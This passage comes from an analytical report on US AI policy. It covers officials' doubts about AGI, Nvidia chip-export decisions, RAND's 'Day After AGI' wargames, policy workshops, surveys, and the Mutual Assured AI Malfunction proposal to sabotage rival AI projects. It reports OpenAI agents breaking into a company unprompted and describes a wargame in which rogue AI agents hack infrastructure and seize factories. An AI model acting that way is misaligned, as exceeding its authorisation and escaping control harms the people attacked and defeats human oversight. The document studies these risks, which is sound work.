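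## Sceptical officials and whether doubt restrains them

Several officials who shaped Trump's AI policy did not believe AGI was near. If doubt restrains governments, they should have felt less urgency than Biden's advisers did, or done less to hold China back.

### What the doubters said

Sriram Krishnan, then the White House's senior policy adviser on AI, was the bluntest of the sceptical officials. In August 2025, shortly after OpenAI released GPT-5 to widespread disappointment, he called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong" (quoted in Transformer). Altman had made this easier to say. In January he had written that OpenAI was confident it knew how to build AGI, but by August he was saying the term was not useful, according to *AGI talk is out in Silicon Valley’s latest vibe shift* (Goldman, 2025).

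David Sacks, then Trump's chief adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, explained his doubts in a post on 9 August, which Marginal Revolution's *David Sacks is correct* (2025) reproduces. He wrote that "Doomers" had predicted that one model would improve itself and leave the rest behind, but that the leading models had similar scores, companies kept overtaking one another, and each model was developing its own strengths. He called predictions of mass job losses "as overhyped as AGI itself". Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (2025) took his main point to be that competition made it look far-fetched that a single model would dominate. Sacks added that the race was dynamic, "so this could change".

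In a December 2025 radio interview with Hugh Hewitt, *David Sacks, President Trump’s Czar On AI* (2025), Sacks rejected the comparison between AI and nuclear weapons because anyone could use the best models on a phone. He described chatbots as "like a better web search", with no goals of their own. The point about phones is weaker now that the leading laboratories keep their best models to themselves.

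Sacks also doubted the motives of people who raised the alarm. *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025) reports that in November 2025 he blamed a well-funded "Doomer Industrial Complex" for public hostility to AI. After Jacob Coxon's warning in September 2026, he suggested that someone had "orchestrated" Coxon's resignation from Anthropic, according to *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players* (Hallas, 2026). *I am the Hoax Buster* (Basu, 2026) reports that Sacks and his podcast co-hosts also linked the alarm to the coming election and to competition from open-source AI. Trump called a technology conference that week and assured the audience that "the robots will not be taking over".

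Some Democrats had doubts too. The senior Democrat on one House committee told Solender anonymously that Coxon was wrong, and that people who made such extreme predictions usually undermined their own credibility. The same lawmaker thought Congress needed to understand AI better, and supported a select committee partly because other members' staff would then not have to learn the subject.

Similar arguments appeared outside government. *Stop Obsessing Over AGI* (2025), a Center Square commentary from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, praised the AI Action Plan for leaving AGI out. It argued that nobody had clearly defined the term and that dramatic talk brought the laboratories more users, data and revenue.

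Colin Kahl, the Pentagon's top policy official under Biden, doubted the race more than the technology. In *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, Kahl and Mitre called the picture of a sprint to AGI "dangerously incomplete". They argued that the two countries were also competing to use AI in their economies and security agencies, and to shape the world market for it. In January 2026 Kahl argued in *The Myth of the AI Race*, published in Foreign Affairs, that neither country could achieve true dominance. Mitre had told the Senate to prepare for AGI, so a person can take the technology seriously and still reject the race narrative.

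### What each kind of doubt does to the case for a strike

The case for attacking a rival's AI programme requires AGI to be near, decisive and within the rival's reach. Officials must also trust the people who tell them so. The doubters questioned different parts of this:

| Doubt | Who has expressed it | What it takes away | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is not near | Krishnan | the reason to act now | a possible reason to act later |
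| AGI will not be decisive | Sacks in August 2025, Kahl | the fear of permanent defeat | ordinary rivalry |
| The speakers want something | Sacks, Trump, the CNAS commentary | trust in the speakers | the claim, still unexamined |
| China is not racing to AGI | Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke | the target | fear of the AI itself |

Doubt about when AGI will arrive only postpones the question of whether to strike a rival. An official who thinks AGI is twenty years away may still believe that whoever gets it will rule the world, and could favour a strike as soon as their forecast shortens.

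Doubt that AGI would give a country a decisive strategic advantage should last longer than doubt that AGI is near, because fast progress does not refute it. Dan Wang, a writer on Chinese technology quoted by the Lowy Institute, says he is sceptical only of that advantage, not of AI. He thinks America should build more power stations, revive its factories and help companies use AI. Someone with this view could accept that AGI will arrive next year and still see no reason to attack anyone.

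If China is not trying to build AGI, there is no Chinese AGI project to destroy. Intelligence agencies can also keep checking whether China is trying. Transformer argues that a serious state effort would need to concentrate the country's computing power, and that Beijing has made no concerted move to do so. A sudden order to pool chips from several companies would be a warning sign.

Doubt about motives is the weakest of the four, because a claim can be both self-serving and true. An official who dismisses a claim as a sales pitch without checking it has learned only that the speaker may be biased.

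In September 2026 Sacks and Trump also said they did not believe that AI might escape human control, a doubt that leaves the whole case for a strike intact. Fear of losing control is one of the best reasons for Washington and Beijing to cooperate, since a rogue system could harm both. *Trump’s AI stance is politically toxic* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that Trump wrote "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" in the same week. An official who believes that AI is safe for its owner and gives the winner everything has more reason to fight over it than one who thinks it might kill everybody. But Trump also believed that America was well ahead, which gave him less reason to fight.

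### Selling chips instead of withholding them

Doubt changed American policy most visibly on chip exports. Sacks held the diffusion view, and Transformer quotes him defining winning as a world that "runs on the American technology stack, rather than China's". On that view, selling chips to China can help America win.

He argued to Hugh Hewitt that Nvidia's sales to China take revenue that Huawei, China's leading chip designer, would otherwise use to expand and then export cheap chips around the world. He said the sales also keep China's several hundred thousand AI developers writing programs for CUDA, Nvidia's software platform, which makes switching to Chinese chips inconvenient.

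Officials began to act on this in 2025, though not consistently. In April the administration stopped Nvidia from selling China the H20, a chip designed to comply with American export limits. It reversed the decision three months later, according to Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. In May Sacks defended exports of advanced chips to the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia by citing the need "to win the AI race", as Foreign Affairs' *The Real AI Race* notes. In December Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell China the more powerful H200. A month later his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told a House subcommittee that exporting American technology to partners was one of the AI Action Plan's three priorities, according to the hearing record in Lima-Strong's *Transcript* (2026).

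Sacks supported selling China the H200, which he called a "lagging" chip, and withholding the leading ones, though he admitted that people would always argue about where to draw the line. His policy relaxed the Biden controls without abandoning them. If he was wrong about AGI, the policy was risky, because Chinese laboratories could train models on the H200 regardless of how the sale affected Huawei.

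Few H200s reached China. Sacks said in December 2025 that Beijing seemed likely to refuse them in order to protect Huawei. In July 2026 Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, told Congress that there had been "minimal exports" so far, according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). Kessler had also pressed his staff to approve the sales faster, according to three people cited in The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*. China's refusal is understandable, because American officials had said openly that they wanted to keep Chinese developers dependent. Chinese officials could see that as a threat even though no American was talking about AGI or force.

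In November 2026 American policy moved back towards denying China advanced chips. On 16 November the Commerce Department tightened its rules to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips in overseas data centres, according to Outlook India's *US-China AI Chip War* (2026). Hindustan Times' *US tightens AI chip export restrictions ahead of Trump's visit to China* (2026) describes an administration divided over chip sales. On 17 November Nvidia's acting chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company would stop selling the H200 in China, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). Nvidia still had the American government's permission to sell it there, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). Later that week the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said older Nvidia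 chips needed no further restrictions, according to ABC News' *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026).

The new rule does not fit well with Sacks's reasoning. A Chinese company that rents Nvidia chips abroad depends on American technology without owning it, which is close to what he said he wanted. Officials who preferred to slow China's AI must still have had influence. They may also just have been closing a loophole, since Chinese companies could rent chips they were not allowed to buy.

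Doubt about AGI helped soften restrictions on chip sales to China for a while, though Nvidia also wanted the sales and the government would share the revenue. The diffusion view also gives officials a reason to avoid force besides fear of retaliation, because a government that hopes to sell chips to Chinese data centres has little to gain by wrecking them.

### A race that must still be won

Sceptical officials continued to talk about a race. Hewitt told Sacks that AI has no silver medal and that America must not come second, and Sacks agreed. Hewitt then asked why the loser could not catch up. The idea of decisive strategic advantage depends on the answer. Sacks said that an exponentially growing lead was "possible", but he relied mainly on the commercial argument that the country whose platform attracts the most developers becomes very hard to displace.

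This claim about lasting advantage does not depend on AGI. In bargaining theory it is much less dangerous than the AGI version, because customers take years to change platforms, so the country that is behind has time to respond. But an official who hears only that second place is worthless may not ask how the loss would happen. Wang, who shares Sacks's doubt about a decisive advantage, avoids this problem by saying that the race has no clear end and no "shiny medal for first place".

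Even a careful reader could miss the difference between a gradual commercial competition and a race with one winner. Krishnan helped write the AI Action Plan, which does not mention AGI and promotes exports. Yet Kahl, responding to the plan's language about dominance, wrote in Foreign Affairs that the government was treating AI as a contest with a single finish line and a single victor. Chinese officials, who cannot question the officials who wrote it, have even less reason to assume that the plan describes a commercial competition.

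Sacks also used the race with China to argue against regulation. He told Hewitt that America could lose it because of a patchwork of state laws, and in January 2026 he warned that it could also lose because of pessimism, according to Fortune (2026). In June, after leaving his post as AI czar, he said that America was only six to nine months ahead of China and that "every month counts", as Fox Business' *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China* reports.

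That is hard to reconcile with Sacks's post of August 2025. If companies keep overtaking one another, a lead of a few months is worth little. Sacks could reply that even a short lead helps American companies win customers first, but one month can hardly decide which technology the world adopts. A lead of months would matter that much only in something like the fast takeoff he had dismissed.

Other doubters were more consistent. *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) argues that the contest with China is not a race and is not worth pursuing. In the White House, doubt about AGI did little to reduce the sense of urgency, which officials directed at exports, data centres and deregulation.

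### What changed during 2026

Krishnan did not retract his statement, but his work in 2026 suggests he took the dangers of existing models seriously. In May he helped broker an agreement under which Google, Microsoft and xAI would give the government early access to new models. *Trump's top AI adviser Sriram Krishnan is stepping down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that officials would have 30 days to assess the models' abilities and security risks before release. Krishnan left the White House at the end of June. In a farewell message quoted in ANI's *White House AI Adviser Krishnan to Step Down* (2026), he credited Trump's leadership for America's lead in "the AI race".

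Sacks raised his estimate of what AI could do. Six months after he compared chatbots to web search, he told Fox Business that Anthropic's Mythos model was "at the level of a cyber weapon". He still saw very little evidence that a catastrophe was imminent, though he said he was open to the possibility. The Hugging Face break-in in July did not change his mind, and in September he said the alarm was "becoming a panic", according to CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*.

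Trump's position shifted back and forth. In May, technology billionaires persuaded him to back off an executive order on AI, according to *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (Kahn, 2026). Less than two weeks later, he signed the order that set up a voluntary framework for frontier models. In September, he called the fear of AI a hoax and then signed an accord with AI companies about controlling the technology.

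CNAS published a wider range of views as the evidence grew. *Look Before We Leap on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a CNAS commentary published in The Dispatch that December, said that policymakers should still prepare for AGI even though nobody knew whether it was possible. After the July 2026 break-in, CNAS researchers Ruby Scanlon and Janet Egan wrote that Washington must not ignore the warning. Think tanks publish authors who disagree, so this is weak evidence that any one person changed their mind.

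### When doubt gives way suddenly

Krishnan's "proven wrong" verdict relied heavily on how one product was received. Obsolete's *No, AI Progress is Not Grinding to a Halt* replied that the claim that AI had hit a wall was false and had been shaped by inflated expectations. The results of 2026 supported that reply. Events also soon undercut Sacks's statement in August 2025 that AI models were "still at zero" in setting their own objectives. Within a year, OpenAI's agents had broken into a company that nobody had told them to attack.

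Doubts based on the weaknesses of current models can disappear when a laboratory releases the next one, and an official who changes their mind that late has fewer choices. Suppose a treaty with inspections takes three years to negotiate, chip controls take a year to have much effect, and a cyberattack takes a month to prepare. An official convinced four years before AGI can try any of these, but one convinced six months before it has time only for the cyberattack, defensive measures and emergency talks. Years of doubt followed by sudden belief could therefore be more dangerous than moderate concern throughout.

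The surprises of 2026 did not have this effect. Congress turned against the AI companies after the break-in and Coxon's warning. In early December the White House's cyber office, the NSA and the government's cybersecurity agency issued a joint statement on advances in cryptography and cybersecurity. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI #197* that the government and eight large companies were urging a rapid move to encryption that quantum computers cannot break, which is a purely defensive response.

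But most of these surprises came from American systems, so they gave Washington no foreign target. Mowshowitz expects AI to gain more abilities that nobody has considered, and thinks some could have terrifying consequences if American companies did not have a large lead. A Chinese breakthrough would be a harder test of whether doubt restrains officials. The nearest example is DeepSeek's R1 model, which surprised many Americans in January 2025. Sacks responded that the race was very competitive and that Trump had been right to revoke Biden's AI order. He wanted fewer rules for American companies, not action against DeepSeek. R1 was only a limited test, though, because it looked like a cheap competitor and gave people little reason to think China would gain lasting dominance.

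Doubt can also lead officials to miss a real danger while there is still time to deal with it. In September 2026 Trump asked why chief executives would seek regulations that could cripple their own companies, and treated the request as suspicious, although a request that could hurt the people making it is usually a sign of sincerity. Sacks raised a better objection when he asked why the companies needed the government's permission to slow down. But a company that slows down alone may fall behind its competitors, so its leaders could sincerely want a rule that binds everyone. The objection is therefore not decisive, although *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (Bolt, 2026) presents it that way.

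### Warnings that lose their force

The anonymous House Democrat had heard extreme predictions before and had learned to discount them. That habit is reasonable, but it can fail badly when the danger is real and its timing is uncertain.

If a forecaster correctly warns every year that a disaster has a 10 per cent chance of happening in the next twelve months, there is still a 59 per cent chance that five years will pass without one. By then many listeners will have stopped paying attention, although the sixth year is as dangerous as the first. If the danger grows over time, as it would with steadily improving AI, the warnings become less persuasive while the risk rises.

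False alarms also increase the authority of the people who doubted them. In the spring of 1973 Israel put its forces on alert after warnings of an Egyptian attack that did not come. The head of military intelligence had thought war unlikely, and being right gave him more influence. In October he again thought war unlikely, but Egypt and Syria attacked. GPT-5's poor reception similarly helped Krishnan and Sacks, because it seemed to confirm their doubts that AGI was near.

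Warnings about AI in general have remained credible despite repetition. In September 2026, more than three years after company leaders signed the statement on extinction, 60 per cent of American voters thought that AI executives were "telling the truth about real dangers", according to polling cited by Hashim and colleagues. The July break-in had probably given people a new reason to take the warnings seriously.

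Officials may be less ready to believe warnings about China, since no comparable incident has supported them. Altman's story of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" went unconfirmed in 2017. If Beijing started such a project now, some officials would dismiss the first accurate report because they had heard the claim before, and would lose time for talks and safeguards. Forecasters can reduce this problem by saying in advance what would prove them wrong, so that one failed prediction does not discredit the rest. Doubters could likewise name the result that would change their minds.

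## Crisis exercises, workshops and surveys

Officials risk little by making speeches, and real decisions usually have several causes. In a crisis exercise, researchers give a group of experienced people the same alarming news and ask what the president should do about it. The researchers take notes as the players choose between options and defend their choices to one another. Exercises can therefore provide evidence about whether a sense of urgency leads to preventive action, while hearings and strategies offer almost none.

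### RAND's "Day After AGI" exercises

RAND runs a series of such exercises called "Day After AGI". By autumn 2025 it had completed 52 runs of nine scenarios, totalling more than 1,400 player hours, according to Girven, a RAND researcher. RAND's Center for the Geopolitics of AGI, which is responsible for the series, now says it has run hundreds of simulations.

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes the format of RAND's crisis exercises. Ten to 16 people spend two hours on a crisis set 12 to 18 months in the future. They usually play the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, the cabinet-level group that advises the president on security, and a facilitator plays the national security adviser. The players receive two rounds of news, discuss options prepared by their fictional staff, and recommend a course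 of action. They represent the interests of their assigned office but don't have to imitate the person who holds it. RAND analysts then search the notes for the judgements on which the discussion depended and for the capabilities and plans that players wished they had.

"Two Moonshots" is the scenario closest to the strong AGI claim. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) summarises six runs of it. In the first round, US intelligence agencies report that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion on a programme to achieve AGI within 12 months. In the second, a leading American AI company asks the government for direct support because it has crossed a performance threshold that it says represents AGI.

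Players first had to decide how much of this to believe. The Chinese timetable implied that AGI was a year away, and the company claimed that it had already arrived. Players wanted the government to be able to check such claims quickly. Intelligence agencies had found nothing to support Altman's similar story in 2017, but in the exercise they reported the Chinese programme themselves. Players therefore had little reason to doubt that China was trying to build AGI, though they could still question whether it would succeed.

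The players showed considerable urgency. They often recommended capital investment and looser energy regulation to remove bottlenecks slowing American companies. They also identified ways to give AI laboratories access to sensitive or even classified data, which went beyond most of the companies' public requests.

The players disagreed about China. Those who worried more about falling behind than about threats to humanity wanted to counter China's progress or speed up America's. Those who emphasised safety were willing to give up some of America's advantage to reach an understanding with Beijing. Those who thought AGI would give the first country to build it a lasting advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have required bypassing the government's usual procedures. Those procedures give lawyers, diplomats and military planners a chance to object to a rash proposal.

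All the players had heard the same short timeline, so the timeline alone cannot explain why some wanted to confront China and others wanted to negotiate. They seem to have differed in what they expected AGI to do for its owner and how much they feared the technology itself. This fits the inequality from bargaining theory, in which a near date matters little unless AGI is also decisive, and Frelinger and Mueller's view that expectations of an overwhelming first-mover advantage drive the race. The evidence is only a correlation, though, and players who already favoured a hard line on China might have found the idea of a first-mover advantage attractive for that reason. Predd and colleagues' summary describes tendencies without counting players, so the group that wanted an understanding with Beijing could have been large or very small.

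### Did anyone recommend sabotage?

The summary of "Two Moonshots" does not mention sabotage, cyberattacks or military strikes. Its phrase "actions to counter China's AI progress" could cover either a cyberattack on a Chinese laboratory or tighter chip controls. Players considered options that might help American AI but "could undermine strategic and crisis stability" between the United States and China. Their view of the first-mover advantage affected how seriously they took these options. An attack would fit that description, as would an American crash programme if it frightened Beijing.

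The six runs are therefore fair evidence that people who expect a decisive advantage will accept more danger to get it. They are weak evidence about the use of force, because it is unclear whether any group recommended an attack or considered and rejected one. AI wargames can end in force. In one less formal game, non-nuclear missile strikes on data centres removed much of the world's computing power.

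The "Robot Insurgency" exercises, which RAND ran four times from spring 2025, provide clearer evidence about the use of force, but players were responding to an attack, not a forecast. In the first round, an unknown attacker has hacked vehicles, drones, robots and infrastructure across the United States, killing 26 people in Los Angeles. A week later, players learn that the attackers are uncontrolled AI agents, which have spread around the world and begun taking over factories.

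Players said that if China had launched the attack, it would be an act of war, and they would want an assertive response to preempt Chinese moves elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If a rogue AI was responsible, they would want to cooperate quickly with China to lock down networks before the AI could spread. They recognised that the United States could hardly mobilise against China while asking for its help. A wrong guess about who was responsible could lead to war between two countries that both had reason to stop the disaster.

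Uncertainty about further attacks also made players favour more aggressive responses and more preventive action, even if disruptive. In this scenario, "preventive" mostly meant shutting down or isolating domestic systems that an attacker might use next. It did not mean attacking a state because of what it might build later, so the finding is poor evidence that AGI forecasts make officials want a preventive strike. Players favoured some measures regardless of who was to blame, such as strengthening the cyber defences of infrastructure and military communications.

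The Hugging Face break-in of July 2026 was a much smaller version of this scenario. OpenAI acknowledged that its own agents were responsible, so officials did not have to decide whether China had done it.

A later scenario dealt with biological threats. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) lists capabilities that would help the government prepare, including monitoring the spread of dangerous technology, early warning of outbreaks, and more intelligence and counterintelligence. Building these capabilities would be expensive and would show urgency, but none requires an attack on anyone.

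### Who played, and who paid

It would be easy to read these results as the choices of officials, but many players were not officials. Smith and colleagues break down the 50 participants in "Robot Insurgency":

| Participants | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current or former government principals | 1 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Current or former government staff | 1 | 0 | 1 | 8 |
| Senior analysts, from RAND or elsewhere | 10 | 6 | 2 | 0 |
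| Junior analysts, from RAND or elsewhere | 2 | 4 | 9 | 0 |

Only 17 of the 50 players had worked in government at these levels, and 11 of those 17 played in the fourth run. The third run had one former or current official among its 12 players. Those from government included former deputy secretaries, civil servants, political appointees and military officers, so the fourth run probably came close to a real meeting. "Two Moonshots" may have had a different mix of players.

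RAND first looked for people whose offices dealt with AI policy, then added agencies whose work AGI might affect. It also invited policymakers who had shown an interest in AI, and people whom other invitees or its own experts recommended. This is a sensible way to find knowledgeable players, but it probably leaves out many doubters, since officials who think AGI is a sales pitch are less likely to attend. The players were therefore probably more inclined to feel urgency than their colleagues were. It is less clear whether they were also more willing to use force, because people who know a lot about AI may fear the technology as much as they fear China.

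The researchers also wrote the crisis and the options. "Two Moonshots" assumes a large Chinese state programme to build AGI, which Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke found no sign of in 2025. It can suggest what Americans might do if their intelligence agencies reported such a programme, but not how likely the agencies are to report one. In "Robot Insurgency", RAND slightly changed the scenario and options between runs to sharpen the discussion, so its runs are not exact repetitions.

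Decisions in an exercise don't kill anyone or lose anyone an election, and no player has to order a real strike. This could make players bolder than they would be in office. It could also make them more cautious, because they gain nothing by recommending a strike in front of colleagues whose respect they value. A two-hour exercise also leaves little time to work out how China would retaliate, which advisers would discuss at length with a real president.

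RAND's centre pays for this work partly with gifts from philanthropists who have long funded research on the dangers of advanced AI, including Open Philanthropy and Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. RAND says donors have no influence over its findings. In July 2025 two RAND researchers, Chorev and Predd, the latter of whom also co-wrote the "Two Moonshots" report, published *America Should Assume the Worst About AI*. They argued that national security leaders should be ready for AI to upend their plans this decade, and perhaps during the current presidential term. The article recommends "humility and caution", and nothing in it favours a strike, so there is little reason to suspect the organisers of steering players towards one. Their views are more likely to affect which crises they choose to simulate. A scenario in which officials act on a report of Chinese AGI that turns out to be false would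 be a good test of how they handle doubt under pressure.

The exercises may also change what officials believe. At two hours a run, 1,400 player hours means roughly 700 seats by autumn 2025, and RAND has run many more exercises since. Each player spends the game treating AGI as imminent. This could make officials more alarmed about China, or more aware of how badly a hasty response could go. RAND could test this by asking players for their estimates before and after the game.

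### Workshops in Ottawa and Washington

In March 2025 the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, and the Privy Council Office, which supports Canada's prime minister and cabinet, held a one-day workshop in Ottawa. About 30 people took part, including security and intelligence officials, AI researchers and industry representatives. Cass-Beggs and da Mota published the results in *AI National Security Scenarios* (2026).

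Participants discussed five possible situations in 2030. In the mildest, AI progress has stalled. In the second, AI is advanced but still short of AGI, and it leaves society vulnerable to misuse and breakdowns. In the other three, artificial superintelligence exists, and either rivals each control one, a single actor controls the only one, or nobody controls it. The organisers chose these scenarios to illustrate neglected dangers and did not weight them by likelihood. Because the day was spent mostly on superintelligence by 2030, it was always likely to end with a call to prepare for it, which was the main finding. The report adds that AGI and its dangers could be as little as one or two years away.

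The Ottawa recommendations call for arms-control agreements and limits on the use of AI in key military decisions to reduce the risk of war between countries with superintelligence. They also suggest that governments consider "protocols for scaled and predictable sabotage and retaliation". The reasoning resembles the case for mutual assured AI malfunction, which Cass-Beggs and da Mota cite. If each side knows roughly how the other will respond to a given provocation, each is less likely to mistake a limited cyberattack for the start of a war.

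This is the clearest sign in any of these meetings that people who advise governments on AI are willing to discuss preventive action as a policy. It does not amount to support for an attack, since the suggestion is paired with arms control and meant to avoid escalation. Governments are asked only to consider the idea, and the report does not necessarily reflect every participant's views. Another recommendation is that governments prevent anyone, including their own companies, from developing AGI until a legitimate process has judged the risk tolerable. The report stresses cooperation throughout but does not explain how governments would stop a country that refused. The organisers already favoured cooperation before the workshop, since the think tank's Global AI Risks Initiative exists to promote international governance of AI.

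The Washington meeting was larger and less dramatic. On 18 September 2025, the Federation of American Scientists, a research group known for its work on nuclear weapons, and the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, gathered about 80 people at the US Capitol. They included the Democratic representatives Bill Foster and Ted Lieu, as well as experts from RAND and the Carnegie Endowment. *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risks* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) summarises the discussion. The Future of Life Institute also paid for the event.

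Participants disagreed widely about what AGI was and when it would arrive. One speaker defined it as the equivalent of millions of programmers limited only by computing power, another as a machine that could "automate the process of automation". Some distrusted all timelines because so many had been wrong, while others noted that experts kept shortening their forecasts. Most agreed that the uncertainty was a reason to plan early. This is a reason for officials not to wait for proof that AGI is near, since planning takes little effort compared with the harm of being caught unprepared.

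Panellists warned against describing competition with China as a simple race to AGI, because Beijing put more emphasis on spreading AI through existing industries. They were also sceptical of a Manhattan Project for AI, which the US-China commission had recommended ten months earlier. Several speakers feared that early users of advanced AI would build up advantages, making governments more sensitive to apparent gaps with their rivals and more likely to miscalculate. The organisers afterwards drew up six policy options, none of which involves sabotage or force. They include independent testing of AI systems, more wargaming, closer work with allies, and a coordinating body modelled partly on the National Counterterrorism Center.

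*AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju et al., 2026), an OpenAI paper, draws on interviews with senior national security leaders about AI's effects on deterrence, national resources and governments' understanding of events. Officials may speak more freely in an interview than on a panel. But OpenAI sells AI to governments and chose whom to interview, so the paper is weak evidence of how common any view is among officials.

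### What surveys have measured

Researchers can reach many more people with a survey than with an exercise, and can ask them all the same question. The largest available survey of officials is *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025). Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues surveyed 524 elected officials from American counties, towns and cities in 2022, and 504 in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT.

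Support for government regulation of AI rose from 56 to 74 per cent between the two surveys, far more than chance would produce with samples of this size. Among Republicans it rose from 43 to 68 per cent. The share of respondents who expected AI to have a negative overall effect up to 2100 rose from 35 to 55 per cent. Hatz and colleagues acknowledge that other events in the same period may have contributed.

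The officials were least sure about war. When asked how AI would affect international conflicts, 26 per cent answered "don't know", and 24 per cent gave the same answer about the probability of war between great powers. Most also felt too poorly informed to make decisions about AI. County commissioners have no part in planning cyberattacks, so Pentagon officials may not share their uncertainty. But the answers do suggest that many elected officials have no fixed opinion on the subject, so a confident briefing could influence them.

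Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang, one of Hatz's co-authors, tested the effect of short timelines directly. They told 2,440 American adults that transformative AI was coming, with dates ranging from 2026 to 2060. ScienceBlog's *Yawning to Unemployment, Warnings About AI Taking Jobs Fall on Deaf Ears* dates the survey to March 2024, so the shortest forecast was about two years away. According to UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI*, people who read a shorter timeline became slightly more anxious about losing their own jobs. But they did not meaningfully change their views on when job losses would happen, or their support for retraining and a universal basic income.

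Menon and Zhang assigned the forecast dates at random, according to UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025), so the message caused the small rise in anxiety. Support for action did not rise, which shows that an alarming forecast can increase people's perception of threat without changing their policy views. But the study asked about jobs, which people may think they can judge from their own experience. A message that China will have AGI in two years appeals to fear of an enemy and could have a stronger effect. The survey also predates 2026, when developments in AI gave people much better reasons to believe a short forecast.

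*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) surveyed 111 AI professionals, about two-thirds of them academics, and found little consensus within or between professional groups on when to deploy AGI. Respondents said when they wanted AGI, not when they expected it. Safety researchers mostly wanted it built "eventually, but not soon", while views in industry varied more.

Expert surveys do not give officials a consistent date for AGI. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, reports that AI researchers surveyed in 2022 gave a median date of 2060 for a 50 per cent chance of human-level machine intelligence. A similar survey a year later gave 2047. Different wordings of the question also produce substantially different dates. In a 2025 survey, a quarter of experts gave AI only a 30 per cent chance of solving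 a Millennium Prize problem, one of a set of famous mathematical problems, by 2040. AI solved one in September 2026. An official could reasonably conclude that experts have been too cautious about AI's abilities, but none of these questions was about whether AGI would let one country dominate another.

Questions about AI and force usually concern AI as a weapon. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026) surveyed 9,000 people in nine countries, including China, Taiwan and the United States, in January 2026. The questions covered six military uses of AI, from decision support that harms nobody to fully autonomous killing. Support for or opposition to these uses does not necessarily show whether someone would support attacks on AI facilities, such as bombing a Chinese data centre or sabotaging a laboratory that builds military AI.

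### The experiment that would answer the question

Nobody appears to have published an experiment that gives national security officials different messages about AGI and measures their support for force. In a fairly simple design, every participant would read a short intelligence assessment of a Chinese AI programme. Half would read that the programme will probably produce AGI within two years, and half within twenty. Independently of that split, half would read that the first country to build AGI will gain a lasting military lead, and half that others will soon catch up. Participants would then rate their support for more computing power, better laboratory security, tighter chip controls, talks with Beijing, a covert cyberattack and a missile strike.

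Bargaining theory predicts that support for an attack will rise mainly when AGI is both near and decisive. With invented figures, support for a covert cyberattack might look like this:

| Assessment | Others soon catch up | Lasting military lead |
|---|---|---|
| AGI in twenty years | 10% | 10% |
| AGI in two years | 10% | 20% |

If the near date instead raised support for computing power and chip controls in both columns but left support for attacks at 10 per cent throughout, it would show that claims that AGI is near produce urgency without readiness to use force. If support for attacks doubled in both columns of the bottom row, a near date would be dangerous even without a belief in decisive advantage, and the theory would need revising.

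The main obstacle is finding enough officials. Researchers would need about 200 people in each of two groups to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference between 10 and 20 per cent at the usual significance level. To show that the date matters only in combination with a lasting lead, they would need about 340 in each of the four groups, or roughly 1,350 altogether. Few governments would let that many serving officials answer questions about attacking China. Retired officials, congressional staff and officers at military colleges would be reasonable substitutes.

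RAND's exercises already bring in people of this kind, and RAND could vary the assessment from one run to the next. But players in the same room influence each other, so a group of 13 provides much less information than 13 people answering separately. Asking each player for a private answer before the discussion would mostly solve this. A second private answer afterwards would show whether talking to colleagues makes people more or less cautious about using force, which matters because presidents usually decide after a meeting.

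The experiment should also ask participants how likely they think China is to reach AGI by the stated date, and how decisive they think AGI would be. Otherwise, a null result might mean that participants believed the assessment and still opposed an attack, or that they didn't believe it. Some versions should state the probable consequences of Chinese retaliation, because a survey that leaves them out would probably overstate support for force.

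## Published proposals for preventive strikes and how they were received

Analysts outside government have openly proposed attacking a rival's AI programme, and some of these analysts used to work for officials or still advise them. Hearings, strategies and lobbying records contain no such open proposals.

### Mutual assured AI malfunction

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang set out the best-known version of the idea in *Superintelligence Strategy* in March 2025. They expected states to sabotage any rival's aggressive bid for sole control of superintelligence, and argued that foreseeing this should deter every government from trying. They called this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, in which two nuclear powers do not attack each other because either could destroy the other in return.

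A nuclear power threatens to respond to an attack, whereas under MAIM a state would act before anyone had attacked it, against a machine that did not yet exist. MAIM is therefore a theory of preventive action, although *Superintelligence Strategy* proposes it in the hope that the threat alone would be enough.

Sabotage could start with spying and covert tampering to spoil a training run. If that failed, a government could attack the computers that control a data centre's power or cooling, and eventually fire missiles at the building. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang thought AI projects were fairly easy to sabotage, and that the leading AI powers were already in a state of mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM).

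The argument has several steps, each of which depends on a different belief:

| Step | Belief it depends on |
|---|---|
| A rival notices a serious bid for superintelligence | outsiders can see the project |
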